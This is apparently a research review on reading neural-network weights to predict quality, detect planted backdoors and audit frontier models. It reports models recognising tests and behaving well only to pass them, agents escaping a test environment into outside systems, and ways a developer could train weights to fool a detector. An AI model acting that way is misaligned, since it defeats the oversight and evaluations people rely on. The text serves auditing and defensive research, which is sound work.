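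| Family | Models | Weighted exponent: R² | Weighted exponent: τ | Largest eigenvalue: R² | Largest eigenvalue: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, second collection | 19 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These R² values come from a line fitted to the same models it scores, so they are recalibrated scores. The rankings are strong, but the members of a family differ mainly in depth. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, the shallowest network was the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate, so counting layers would probably have ranked them about as well. The most informative row is the collection of 19 ResNets, where the exponent clearly improved on the largest eigenvalue alone.

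The team also ran regressions on 108 networks from 17 architectures, out of more than 400 that they examined. They included only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation with test error. Leaving out the families where a measure failed makes the overall result look better than it is. (The preprint's averages for R² and τ are also close to 3.9, a value that neither score can reach, so the results for single families are the ones to rely on.)

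The weighted exponent fails more seriously on OpenAI's early language models, where it gives the worst of five models, GPT, the best score. GPT has the same architecture as GPT2-small, but OpenAI trained it on a much poorer dataset. A lower exponent should mean a better model. GPT scores 7.01, and the four GPT2 models, from small to the 1.5-billion-parameter xl, score 9.62, 9.74, 7.67 and 7.17. GPT scores lowest because many of its layers have unusually small largest eigenvalues, which pull the weighted exponent down.

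A plain average of α avoids this error, because multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change α. It correctly places GPT behind GPT2-small. But it hardly distinguishes the larger GPT2 models, whose averages are 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for xl. Choosing between the two measures requires knowing beforehand whether the models were well trained, which is part of what the measures are meant to assess.

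Comparing different architecture families is even riskier. Most layers of the deepest ResNet have exponents near 2, while some DenseNet layers reach 8, and Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

Other researchers also dispute the power law itself. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) reports formal tests for a power law in the fully connected layers of VGG19 and of AlexNet, a still older image network. Only AlexNet's third fully connected layer passed. For the others, the tests rejected a power law or favoured a version that falls off faster at the end. An exponent can still summarise how widely the eigenvalues spread, but without a power law the physical explanation for why it predicts quality is weaker.

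### Language models with up to 397 billion parameters

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exponent with a Bayesian score, the probability of the training labels given the features the network computes just before its final layer, averaged over all possible final layers. If the final layer fits the training data exactly, that layer's weights alone determine the score, apart from terms that are equal for all models trained on the same data.

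The score has one free constant. With that set to its best value, the score becomes

(1 + log 2π)/2 + ½ log(A/G),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of the final layer's WᵀW and G is their geometric mean. Lower is better. Eigenvalues of 1, 2 and 4 have A = 2.33 and G = 2, which gives a score of 1.50. Eigenvalues of 0.5, 2 and 8 have the same G but a larger A of 3.5, which gives 1.70.

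Here a wider spread makes the score worse, whereas in the power-law theory a heavy tail is a good sign. Wilson and colleagues reconcile the two by modelling the eigenvalues with a distribution with two parameters, κ and β. For a fixed κ, the score is best at one ratio κ/β, so a tail can be too light or too heavy. When they trained a ResNet-50 well past the point where it fitted its training images, its test error was lowest when the ratio reached this optimum.

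They then compared the score with published accuracies using Spearman's correlation, which, like τ, considers only ranks and runs from −1 to 1. Lower scores are better, so a good result is close to −1.

- For a large set of ImageNet networks of different architectures, the correlation was −0.71.
- For six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, it was −0.66 with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.
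- For six Qwen3.5 language models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, it was −0.77 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

The 397-billion-parameter model is by far the largest that any of these methods has scored, but the method used on it reads only one of its matrices. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the final layer holds about 2% of the weights.

Six models is also a very small sample. A random ordering would match or beat the Pythia result about 9% of the time and the Qwen result about 5% of the time. Larger models in a family usually score higher on benchmarks, so sorting by parameter count could well give a better ranking than either.

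The theory gives little support for comparing models of different sizes. A language model's final layer has more outputs (one for each word or word piece in its vocabulary) than inputs, so it needs a second version of the formula. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not strictly allow comparisons between models whose final layers have different widths, although it still correlated with accuracy. The derivation also assumes that the model fits its training data exactly, which large language models often don't do.

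The score failed completely on vision transformers and on networks that apply dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) just before the final layer. The older power-law measures did just as badly on these networks.

Within a single training run the score did much better, with a correlation with test error above 0.9 for ResNet-50 and for two Pythia models. But the team set the free constant using the moment when test error was lowest, which can't be known without test data. Recomputing the constant from the weights at each point in training gave poor correlations for the image networks.

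### Detecting planted backdoors

A classifier trained on large models can learn patterns that no formula specifies. The biggest programme of this kind looked for backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier might mistake one traffic sign for another whenever the image contains a red polygon.

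IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in AI models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest have a few small layers and the largest has 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had not seen.

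Several detectors used only the weights. One computed statistics for each layer, such as the mean, variance, norms and largest singular values, and passed them to decision trees, much like the 2020 accuracy predictor. A simpler one subtracted the weights of a reference model, normalised each layer's weights, selected the 1,000 most informative weights and fitted a logistic regression to them.

The results below are AUCs, where an AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The parameter counts are averages estimated from file sizes, assuming four bytes per weight.

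| Type of model | Average parameters | Training models | Layer statistics | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents, first round | 80,000 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 17 million | 222 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Object detectors | 74 million | 121 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models | 140 million | 120 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

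About a hundred examples were often enough to read models of more than 100 million parameters, though not the object detectors. One reason is that the programme made many of its models by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. Variants of the same base model keep their neurons in the same order and differ only slightly in their weights, so a classifier can compare them weight by weight. For the question-answering models, the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 when a reference model was not subtracted first.

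An experiment with sorted weights supports this explanation. Sorting the weights within each layer removes the arbitrary order of the neurons. For models trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classify traffic signs. For fine-tuned models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers, because the order in these models carried useful information.

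AUC, like τ, measures only ranking, so the predicted probabilities can still be poor. In one malware-detection round, predictions from the layer statistics had an AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97 (lower is better). Assigning every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor would have given a cross-entropy of 0.69.

For a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection from layer statistics got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, whereas a small one needs bigger changes that stand out. They add that larger models also yield more features, which require more training examples, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable. The result concerns how visible a backdoor is at each size, not whether a detector trained on small models would work on larger ones. The linear classifier can't be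 tested for that because its 1,000 selected weights belong to one particular architecture.

Learning directly from all the weights ran into memory limits. One team built a network that reads raw weight matrices and whose output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. On small malware classifiers, its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that used only histograms of the weights. But processing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 GB of memory on the team's GPU.

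Another detector needs hardly any training examples. A trigger that works on every input forces the network to accept a very wide range of features as the target class, so the final-layer weights for that class tend to be unusually large and positive. The detector can expose a backdoor by adding up the final-layer weights for each class and testing whether one total is an outlier. The natural spread of these totals varies between architectures, so setting a good threshold still takes a collection of known models.

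The 9-billion-parameter models come from the programme's language-model rounds, which had only 11 or 12 training models each, far too few for a classifier of this kind. In one of these rounds, a detector reached a perfect AUC, but it did not use the weights alone. It ran each model and searched for word sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly.

### Probing a network with learned inputs

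Probing methods also run the network, but on learned inputs, called probes, instead of real data. The method runs each network in the zoo on the probes, and a small model predicts the property from the outputs. The probes start as arbitrary vectors and are trained together with the small model. ProbeGen, which Kahana and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a shared generator to produce all the probes. Han and colleagues describe probing as a way to avoid aligning the neurons of different networks.

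This approach handles size more easily because the outputs have the same length for every network that does the same task. With 128 probes and ten classes, a predictor receives 1,280 numbers whether the network has 4,970 parameters or 4.7 million. Reordering neurons, rescaling them, splitting one into two or inserting an identity layer leaves all 1,280 unchanged. Probing therefore avoids the problems caused by shrinking weights and growing sums, but not those caused by training, because a wide network may respond to the probes in ways that no small network in the predictor's training set did.

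The drawback is that the method no longer uses weights alone. Probing is most useful when no suitable test examples are available, such as when a public model comes without documentation of its training data.

### Probing one layer of a fine-tuned model

Newer methods return to reading weights by applying the probes to a single layer. ProbeX (Horwitz et al., 2025) multiplies one weight matrix X by a matrix of learned probes U and classifies the model from the product XU, without running the network.

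In *What Linear Probes Miss*, Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) prove that such probes cannot tell some weight matrices apart whenever there are fewer probes than inputs. For example, the probe (1, 0) gives a response of 2 for a neuron with weights (2, 3) and also for one with weights (2, 7). Multiplying the response by the weights again gives (4, 6) for the first neuron and (4, 14) for the second, which tells them apart. Their method, MVProbe, uses this second multiplication and also probes the matrix from its output side, so it has four sets of responses. It standardises each set because the values from two multiplications can otherwise be much larger and dominate the rest.

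The test used fine-tuned copies of four image models, a ResNet-101 with about 45 million parameters and three vision transformers with about 86 million each. The transformers differ in how they were pretrained. Each copy was fine-tuned on 50 randomly chosen classes of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and the task was to identify those classes from the weights. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Method | ResNet-101 | Supervised transformer | MAE transformer | DINO transformer |
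|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 55.2% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| ProbeGen | 78.3% | 78.5% | 70.7% | 61.3% |
| ProbeX | 81.6% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| ProbeX, four times the size | 87.2% | 90.3% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| MVProbe | 92.2% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 78.3% |

Simple weight statistics predict the accuracy of small CNNs well but barely beat guessing here. The classes a model has learned evidently have little effect on the overall distribution of its weights. Heo and colleagues left graph-based predictors out of this comparison because they needed too many computing resources on large weights and tended to train unstably on a single layer.

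The percentages also come from the best layer for each model. Averaged over all layers, MVProbe's accuracy was 73.8% on the ResNet and 63.0% on the DINO transformer, so a user would first need enough labelled copies to find a good layer.

The second test used low-rank adapters (LoRA) for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Training an adapter keeps the base model's weights fixed and learns pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to some of them. For a layer of 1,280 by 1,280 weights, an adapter of rank 16 stores about 41,000 numbers instead of 1.6 million. Each adapter was trained on one ImageNet class, and the classifier had to identify that class. With 200 classes and 25 adapters per class, ProbeX got 98.5% right and MVProbe 99.8%. With 1,000 classes and only five adapters per class, ProbeX fell to 35.8%, while MVProbe stayed at 97.9%. MVProbe also scored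 98.0% on classes absent from its training set.

These classifiers can handle new classes, but every model they classify is a variant of the base model they were trained on. MVProbe also can't accept a wider layer, because it flattens the probe responses into a list whose length depends on the layer's size. Single-layer probing therefore lacks the fixed-length input that helps whole-network probing handle networks of different sizes.

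### The largest models covered

The table lists the largest model each method has read. Spectral measures have no training set, so for them the last column gives the range of sizes compared.

| Method | Largest model | Property predicted | Were any test models larger than the training models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted exponent (Martin and colleagues) | GPT2-xl, 1.5 billion parameters | Ranking by quality | No training set; compared sizes within a family |
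| Final-layer score (Wilson and colleagues) | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Ranking by benchmark accuracy | No training set; compared 2 to 397 billion |
| Layer statistics and linear classifier (Reese and colleagues) | Question-answering models, about 140 million parameters on average | Presence of a backdoor | No separate test of larger models |
| MVProbe on fine-tuned models (Heo and colleagues) | Vision transformers, about 86 million parameters | Classes used in fine-tuning | No, same base model |
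| MVProbe on adapters (Heo and colleagues) | One 1,280 × 1,280 layer of a Stable Diffusion adapter | Class the adapter has learned | No, same base model |
| ProbeGen (as tested by Heo and colleagues) | Vision transformers, about 86 million parameters | Classes used in fine-tuning | No, same base model |

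## Could reading weights alone ever serve to audit a frontier model?

No one has audited a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) by applying a trained predictor to its weights alone. The predictor would have to learn from far smaller networks, which lack some of the abilities an auditor wants to know about. There is also less need for a predictor, because an auditor who has the model's weights can simply run it. Computation is probably not an obstacle.

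### Computation

A GMN normally stores a list of numbers for every weight. If each list has 64 four-byte numbers, the lists for a network with a trillion weights take up 256 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 4,000 GPUs with 64 GB each. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues ran out of memory on GPUs of that size with transformers of only 21 million parameters. Han and colleagues call working directly on the full weights of large models "computationally prohibitive".

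Ma and colleagues avoid this with a matrix-product design, a GMN that uses weights only in matrix multiplication. It stores one list per neuron rather than one per weight, and each weight multiplies the list of the neuron it comes from. If the trillion weights form 2,500 matrices of 20,000 by 20,000, these matrices feed 50 million neurons, whose lists take up 12.8 GB.

The matrix-product design also needs little computation. When messages travel only forwards, it uses each weight in 64 multiplications per round, while an ordinary GMN that puts every message through a small neural network with 64 units per layer needs at least 64 × 64 = 4,096 per weight. Running a dense network on one vector uses each weight once, so a round of the matrix-product design takes about as much computation as passing 64 vectors through the network. In a language model, where one vector stands for one token (a word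 or part of a word), that is about the computation needed to run the model on a fifty-word paragraph.

In a network with 100 layers, the first layer needs 100 rounds to influence the last. That requires 6,400 vectors, equivalent to a document of roughly 5,000 words, or twice as many if messages also travel backwards. Loading the weights from disk would probably take longer than the calculation. At two bytes each, the weights occupy 2 terabytes, and loading them at 10 GB per second takes more than three minutes.

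If each input neuron starts with its own list of 64 numbers, the matrix-product predictor does something close to running the network on 64 learned inputs with a different activation function. The lists form 64 input vectors, which the predictor multiplies by the first weight matrix. It then mixes the results, applies a learned function where the network would apply ReLU, and goes on to the next matrix. Probing runs the network with its real activation function and takes about the same computation per input. An auditor who chooses the matrix-product design over probing therefore loses the network's true outputs and saves little computation.

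Ma and colleagues apply the design to fully connected and convolutional networks, whereas frontier language models are transformers. Lim and colleagues have shown how to represent a transformer's attention layers as a graph with one edge per weight, so an extension to transformers looks feasible. But attention also multiplies activations by one another, which a predictor that only multiplies lists by weights doesn't reproduce.

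### The gap in size

The largest CNNs in Ma and colleagues' accuracy tests have about 4.7 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model would be about 200,000 times larger. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested their predictor on held-out vision transformers with up to 86 million parameters, but it had trained on networks more than half that size. A trillion-parameter model would still be nearly 12,000 times larger than the largest of those transformers.

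Parameter counts grow with the square of width, so the gap is smaller when measured in width. A network with 200,000 times as many parameters as the 512-filter CNNs would be about 460 times wider at the same depth. If predictors were trained on models with a billion weights, a trillion-weight model of the same depth would be only about 32 times wider. Ma and colleagues' predictors worked well on networks up to 42 times wider than those they were trained on.

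Larger language models usually have more layers as well as greater width, and no published test shows that a predictor can extrapolate in depth. Ma and colleagues' tests also used simple tasks, such as predicting the accuracy of small image classifiers, so they give little indication of how well a predictor could assess a language model's ability to write software or plan an attack.

### Where the labels would come from

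A predictor needs thousands of networks whose true scores someone has measured. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) needed many networks even though their models were tiny. They trained 1,650 classifiers to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups, because each classifier provides only one example of a gap.

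Frontier models are too few and too expensive to train for anyone to collect thousands of them for a predictor to learn from. Thousands of fine-tuned variants of one large model are easier to collect, but a predictor trained on them may work only on models related to that one. Han and colleagues' overview of model zoos includes no zoo of transformer language models. Its only transformer zoo consists of ten pretrained vision transformers, each fine-tuned in 24 ways.

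Someone could train a zoo of small language models instead. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. A billion-weight model trained on a thousandth of the text used for a trillion-weight model would therefore take about a millionth of the compute, and training 3,000 of them would take about 0.3%.

But this low-compute zoo doesn't meet a condition of Ma and colleagues' guarantees, which cover wider networks trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Each small model would have to train on all of the large model's text. That would take a thousandth of the large model's compute, so training 3,000 of them would take three times as much compute as the large model. Ma and colleagues point out that some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because nothing can transfer if the training of wide networks bears no relation to that of narrow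 ones. An auditor who sees only the weights also can't check whether the developer met the condition, because that takes the developer's records of the training data, learning rates and number of steps.

More money wouldn't solve the problem of abilities that only large models have. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. If no model in the zoo can, every label is 0, and a predictor that always outputs 0 fits the data perfectly. Its R² is undefined because the labels don't vary. The predictor would also output 0 for the first model that had the ability, so an auditor relying on it would clear that model.

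A label that varies smoothly, such as how well a model predicts text, avoids the constant zeros that small models get for dangerous abilities. But the auditor would then need a second rule to convert that score into a probability of dangerous abilities, and couldn't learn that rule from small models either.

### What weights could add to running the model

Testing a network directly is a reliable way to measure its accuracy and takes little compute. On CNNs similar in size to those it was trained on, the GMN of Lim and colleagues predicted accuracy from weights with an R² of 0.978. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, its typical error is 15 × √(1 − 0.978), or about 2.2 points. Running a network on 500 randomly chosen test questions gives a standard error of at most 2.2 points and requires no model zoo or extrapolation.

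Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that this holds for other averages too. They varied how much of a classifier an auditor could see, from its predictions alone to all of its hidden layers, as well as the number of queries and the size of the auditor's model. Seeing the hidden layers reduced the error in the estimated fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's model was reasonably large. The fairness gap, like accuracy, is an average over outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

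Their next task gave the opposite result, which suggests that internal access is most useful when outputs can mislead. A dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot these answers. An auditor that saw only the predicted class did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50 however many queries it made. Revealing the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05.

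Outputs of frontier models can mislead because some models recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, reports that Anthropic's alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested, and chose the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a vector that represents awareness of being tested from the model's activations (the numbers its neurons output while it runs), the rate rose to about 8%.

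That correction relied on activations and on running the tests. A predictor that read only the weights would need labelled examples of models that behave well when they notice a test and badly otherwise. Small models are less likely to notice tests, so it would be hard to build a collection of such small models without planting the behaviour, and planted behaviour may leave different traces in the weights from behaviour that emerges in ordinary training.

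### Reading activations instead

Recent audits of large models have mostly used activations when outputs weren't enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions exposed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its outputs didn't mention this.

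Auditing models by reading their weights is becoming more urgent. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic expects auditors to learn less from a model's outputs and written reasoning as the model does more of its thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

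Activation reading also has a practical advantage over weight-based prediction, because one model can supply thousands of labelled examples. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each detector had at most 30,000 parameters and learned from 100 to 3,000 exchanges, each labelled as honest or a lie. Detectors that saw only the text and word probabilities reached an average AUC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 exchanges. Detectors that read one hidden layer's activations averaged 0.92 after 100 exchanges and 0.98 after 3,000.

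Those scores come from the kind of lie the detectors were trained on, in which the model was told to deceive. On other kinds of lies, detectors with full access averaged an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. Two of the detectors fell to 0.49 and 0.47, about chance, on lies in which a model changes its answer under pressure. More training data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. These detectors failed without any change in model size, so a weight-based predictor that must handle both a larger model and a new kind of behaviour faces a harder problem.

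Weights have their clearest advantage over activations in detecting hidden triggers. An activation only gives information about the input that produced it. If a backdoor's trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is one of about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, and an auditor is unlikely to find it by testing. But the weights that implement the backdoor are present even if no one uses the trigger.

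*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version to find the neurons behind a planted backdoor or another trained-in behaviour. This doesn't require a model zoo. The paper also examines models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score on a knowledge test would have been misleading.

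Their comparison needs a base model that the auditor has and trusts. It shows what fine-tuning changed, but not the abilities or flaws the base model already had. Interpreting a neuron also involves looking at the passages that activate it most, so the model has to run at some point.

### Who gets to see the weights

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators typically have black-box access, meaning that they can query a model but can't inspect its weights or activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators see only outputs. The middle level adds some internal information, such as word probabilities or activations, and the highest gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

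The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the code's terms, treating black-box access as "best practice" and full access as a "more innovative" process. Outside evaluators also have little time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

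Outside investigators may get only limited access even after a serious incident. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts public models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and that they could not query the main model involved.

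Full access seems to help. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which the organisers hid an objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. But the training data may have mattered as much as the weights. Goyal and colleagues list weights among the resources that their method could cover but doesn't yet.

Anyone who has the weights can also run the model, record its activations and fine-tune it, so weight reading won't replace those methods for an auditor with full access. It might still help an auditor without access, because the developer could run the auditor's predictor on its own machines and share only the score, which reveals much less about the model than its weights do. This arrangement is unnecessary for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management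 Framework* (2026) describes outside inspection as one of the main benefits of releasing weights, and recommends full auditor access before release.

### The case for optimism

Lim and colleagues had not tried GMNs on billion-parameter networks, but they think GMNs could work at that scale because ordinary graph neural networks already process graphs with billions of edges on modest hardware. A trillion weights would mean a graph hundreds of times larger, but the memory calculation above suggests that the right design could handle it.

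Processing only a sample of each node's neighbours, a common shortcut for large graphs, would work badly here. For example, if a neuron has 20,000 inputs of size 1 and random weights of variance 1/20,000, its total input typically has size 1. Estimating that total by summing 1% of the weighted inputs and multiplying by 100 gives a typical error of about 10, because the sample misses most of the cancellation between positive and negative weights. Sampling is fine for estimating the variance of a layer's weights, but not for tracking what the layer computes.

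Han and colleagues suggest other ways to shrink the problem, all of which they treat as open research questions. Large models repeat similar blocks, so a predictor could learn a shared template and describe each block by how it differs. It could also read only a small fine-tuning module, or compress the weights into the few directions that affect the function most. In an audit, compression may well discard a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, because such a backdoor contributes almost nothing to the model's average behaviour.

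A more ambitious hope is to understand the weights instead of just predicting a score from them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an older image network, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

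If this holds for frontier models, an auditor might not need thousands of labelled networks, because each neuron's role would itself be evidence. But the auditor would still have to work out what the whole model can do from the roles of millions of neurons, and could understand most of them yet miss a harmful mechanism in the rest.

### What evidence an auditor would need

An auditor decides whether a model is safe to release by comparing an estimate with a threshold, so good rankings aren't enough. The auditor also needs to know the size of the estimate's error before seeing the model's true score.

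One test is whether the predictor's stated ranges contain the true value as often as they should. If each range should contain it 90% of the time, an auditor would need 29 larger models in a row without a miss, none of them used in training, to conclude with 95% confidence that the ranges are this reliable. There aren't 29 comparable frontier models with reliable labels. A more realistic plan is to fit the predictor on models with up to a billion weights, test it without adjustment at 10 billion and at 100 billion, and check whether the error grows. Researchers could do much of this on open-weight models without a developer's permission. If the error stayed flat across both steps, that would be good evidence that it would stay flat at the next one, provided that the larger models had not also acquired new abilities.

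False alarms matter as much. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 with backdoors and about 50 without, so about 15% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to nearly half, but confirming a rate below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

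A difference in model size can also change the false-alarm rate without affecting how well the scores rank backdoored models above clean ones. Suppose the scores of small clean models follow a normal distribution, and the auditor sets a threshold that 5% of them exceed. If larger clean models score one standard deviation higher, 26% of them will exceed it. If the scores of backdoored models rise by the same amount, the AUC at the larger size doesn't change. An auditor would therefore have to measure false alarms separately at each size.

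The hardest requirement is that the predictor work on models whose developers want to fool it. Most weight-based predictors are differentiable, so a developer with a copy of the predictor can compute how each weight affects the score and add a penalty for suspicious scores to the training objective. Training would then favour weights that pass the audit while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Han and colleagues note that most work on weight-space methods focuses on performance and efficiency and leaves security largely unexplored.

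Some tricks don't require training. For example, a developer can rescale the neurons of a ReLU network, which changes its weights but not its outputs, to mislead a predictor that treats the two versions differently. Building this symmetry into the predictor prevents that. The matrix-product design offers some further protection. Ma and colleagues prove that small changes to a network's weights, measured by how much they can alter each layer's output, can change the predictor's output by only a limited amount, and that this limit doesn't grow with width. But they don't show that the limit is small, and a developer who retrains a model can make large changes.

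Keeping the predictor secret from the developer would help, but it conflicts with protecting the weights by letting the developer run the predictor. Charnock and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving tools such as secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that neither party can look into. They say these tools must become more efficient before they can handle large-scale computations reliably. An auditor could also train a new predictor after the developer has committed to the final weights. The developer could still train its own predictors on a similar zoo and look for ways to fool them that might also work on the auditor's.

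Researchers could test this. One team would plant a harmful behaviour in a set of models and train them to pass a predictor it had built. A second team would apply a predictor that the first had never had access to, and report how many of the harmful models it caught, how many clean ones it flagged, and how much ordinary ability the harmful models lost during that training. The loss of ability matters because a developer is less likely to attempt an evasion that makes the model noticeably worse. The second team would also have to check that the weights it received were the ones in use, for example by running them on a few hundred prompts and comparing the answers with those of the public service.
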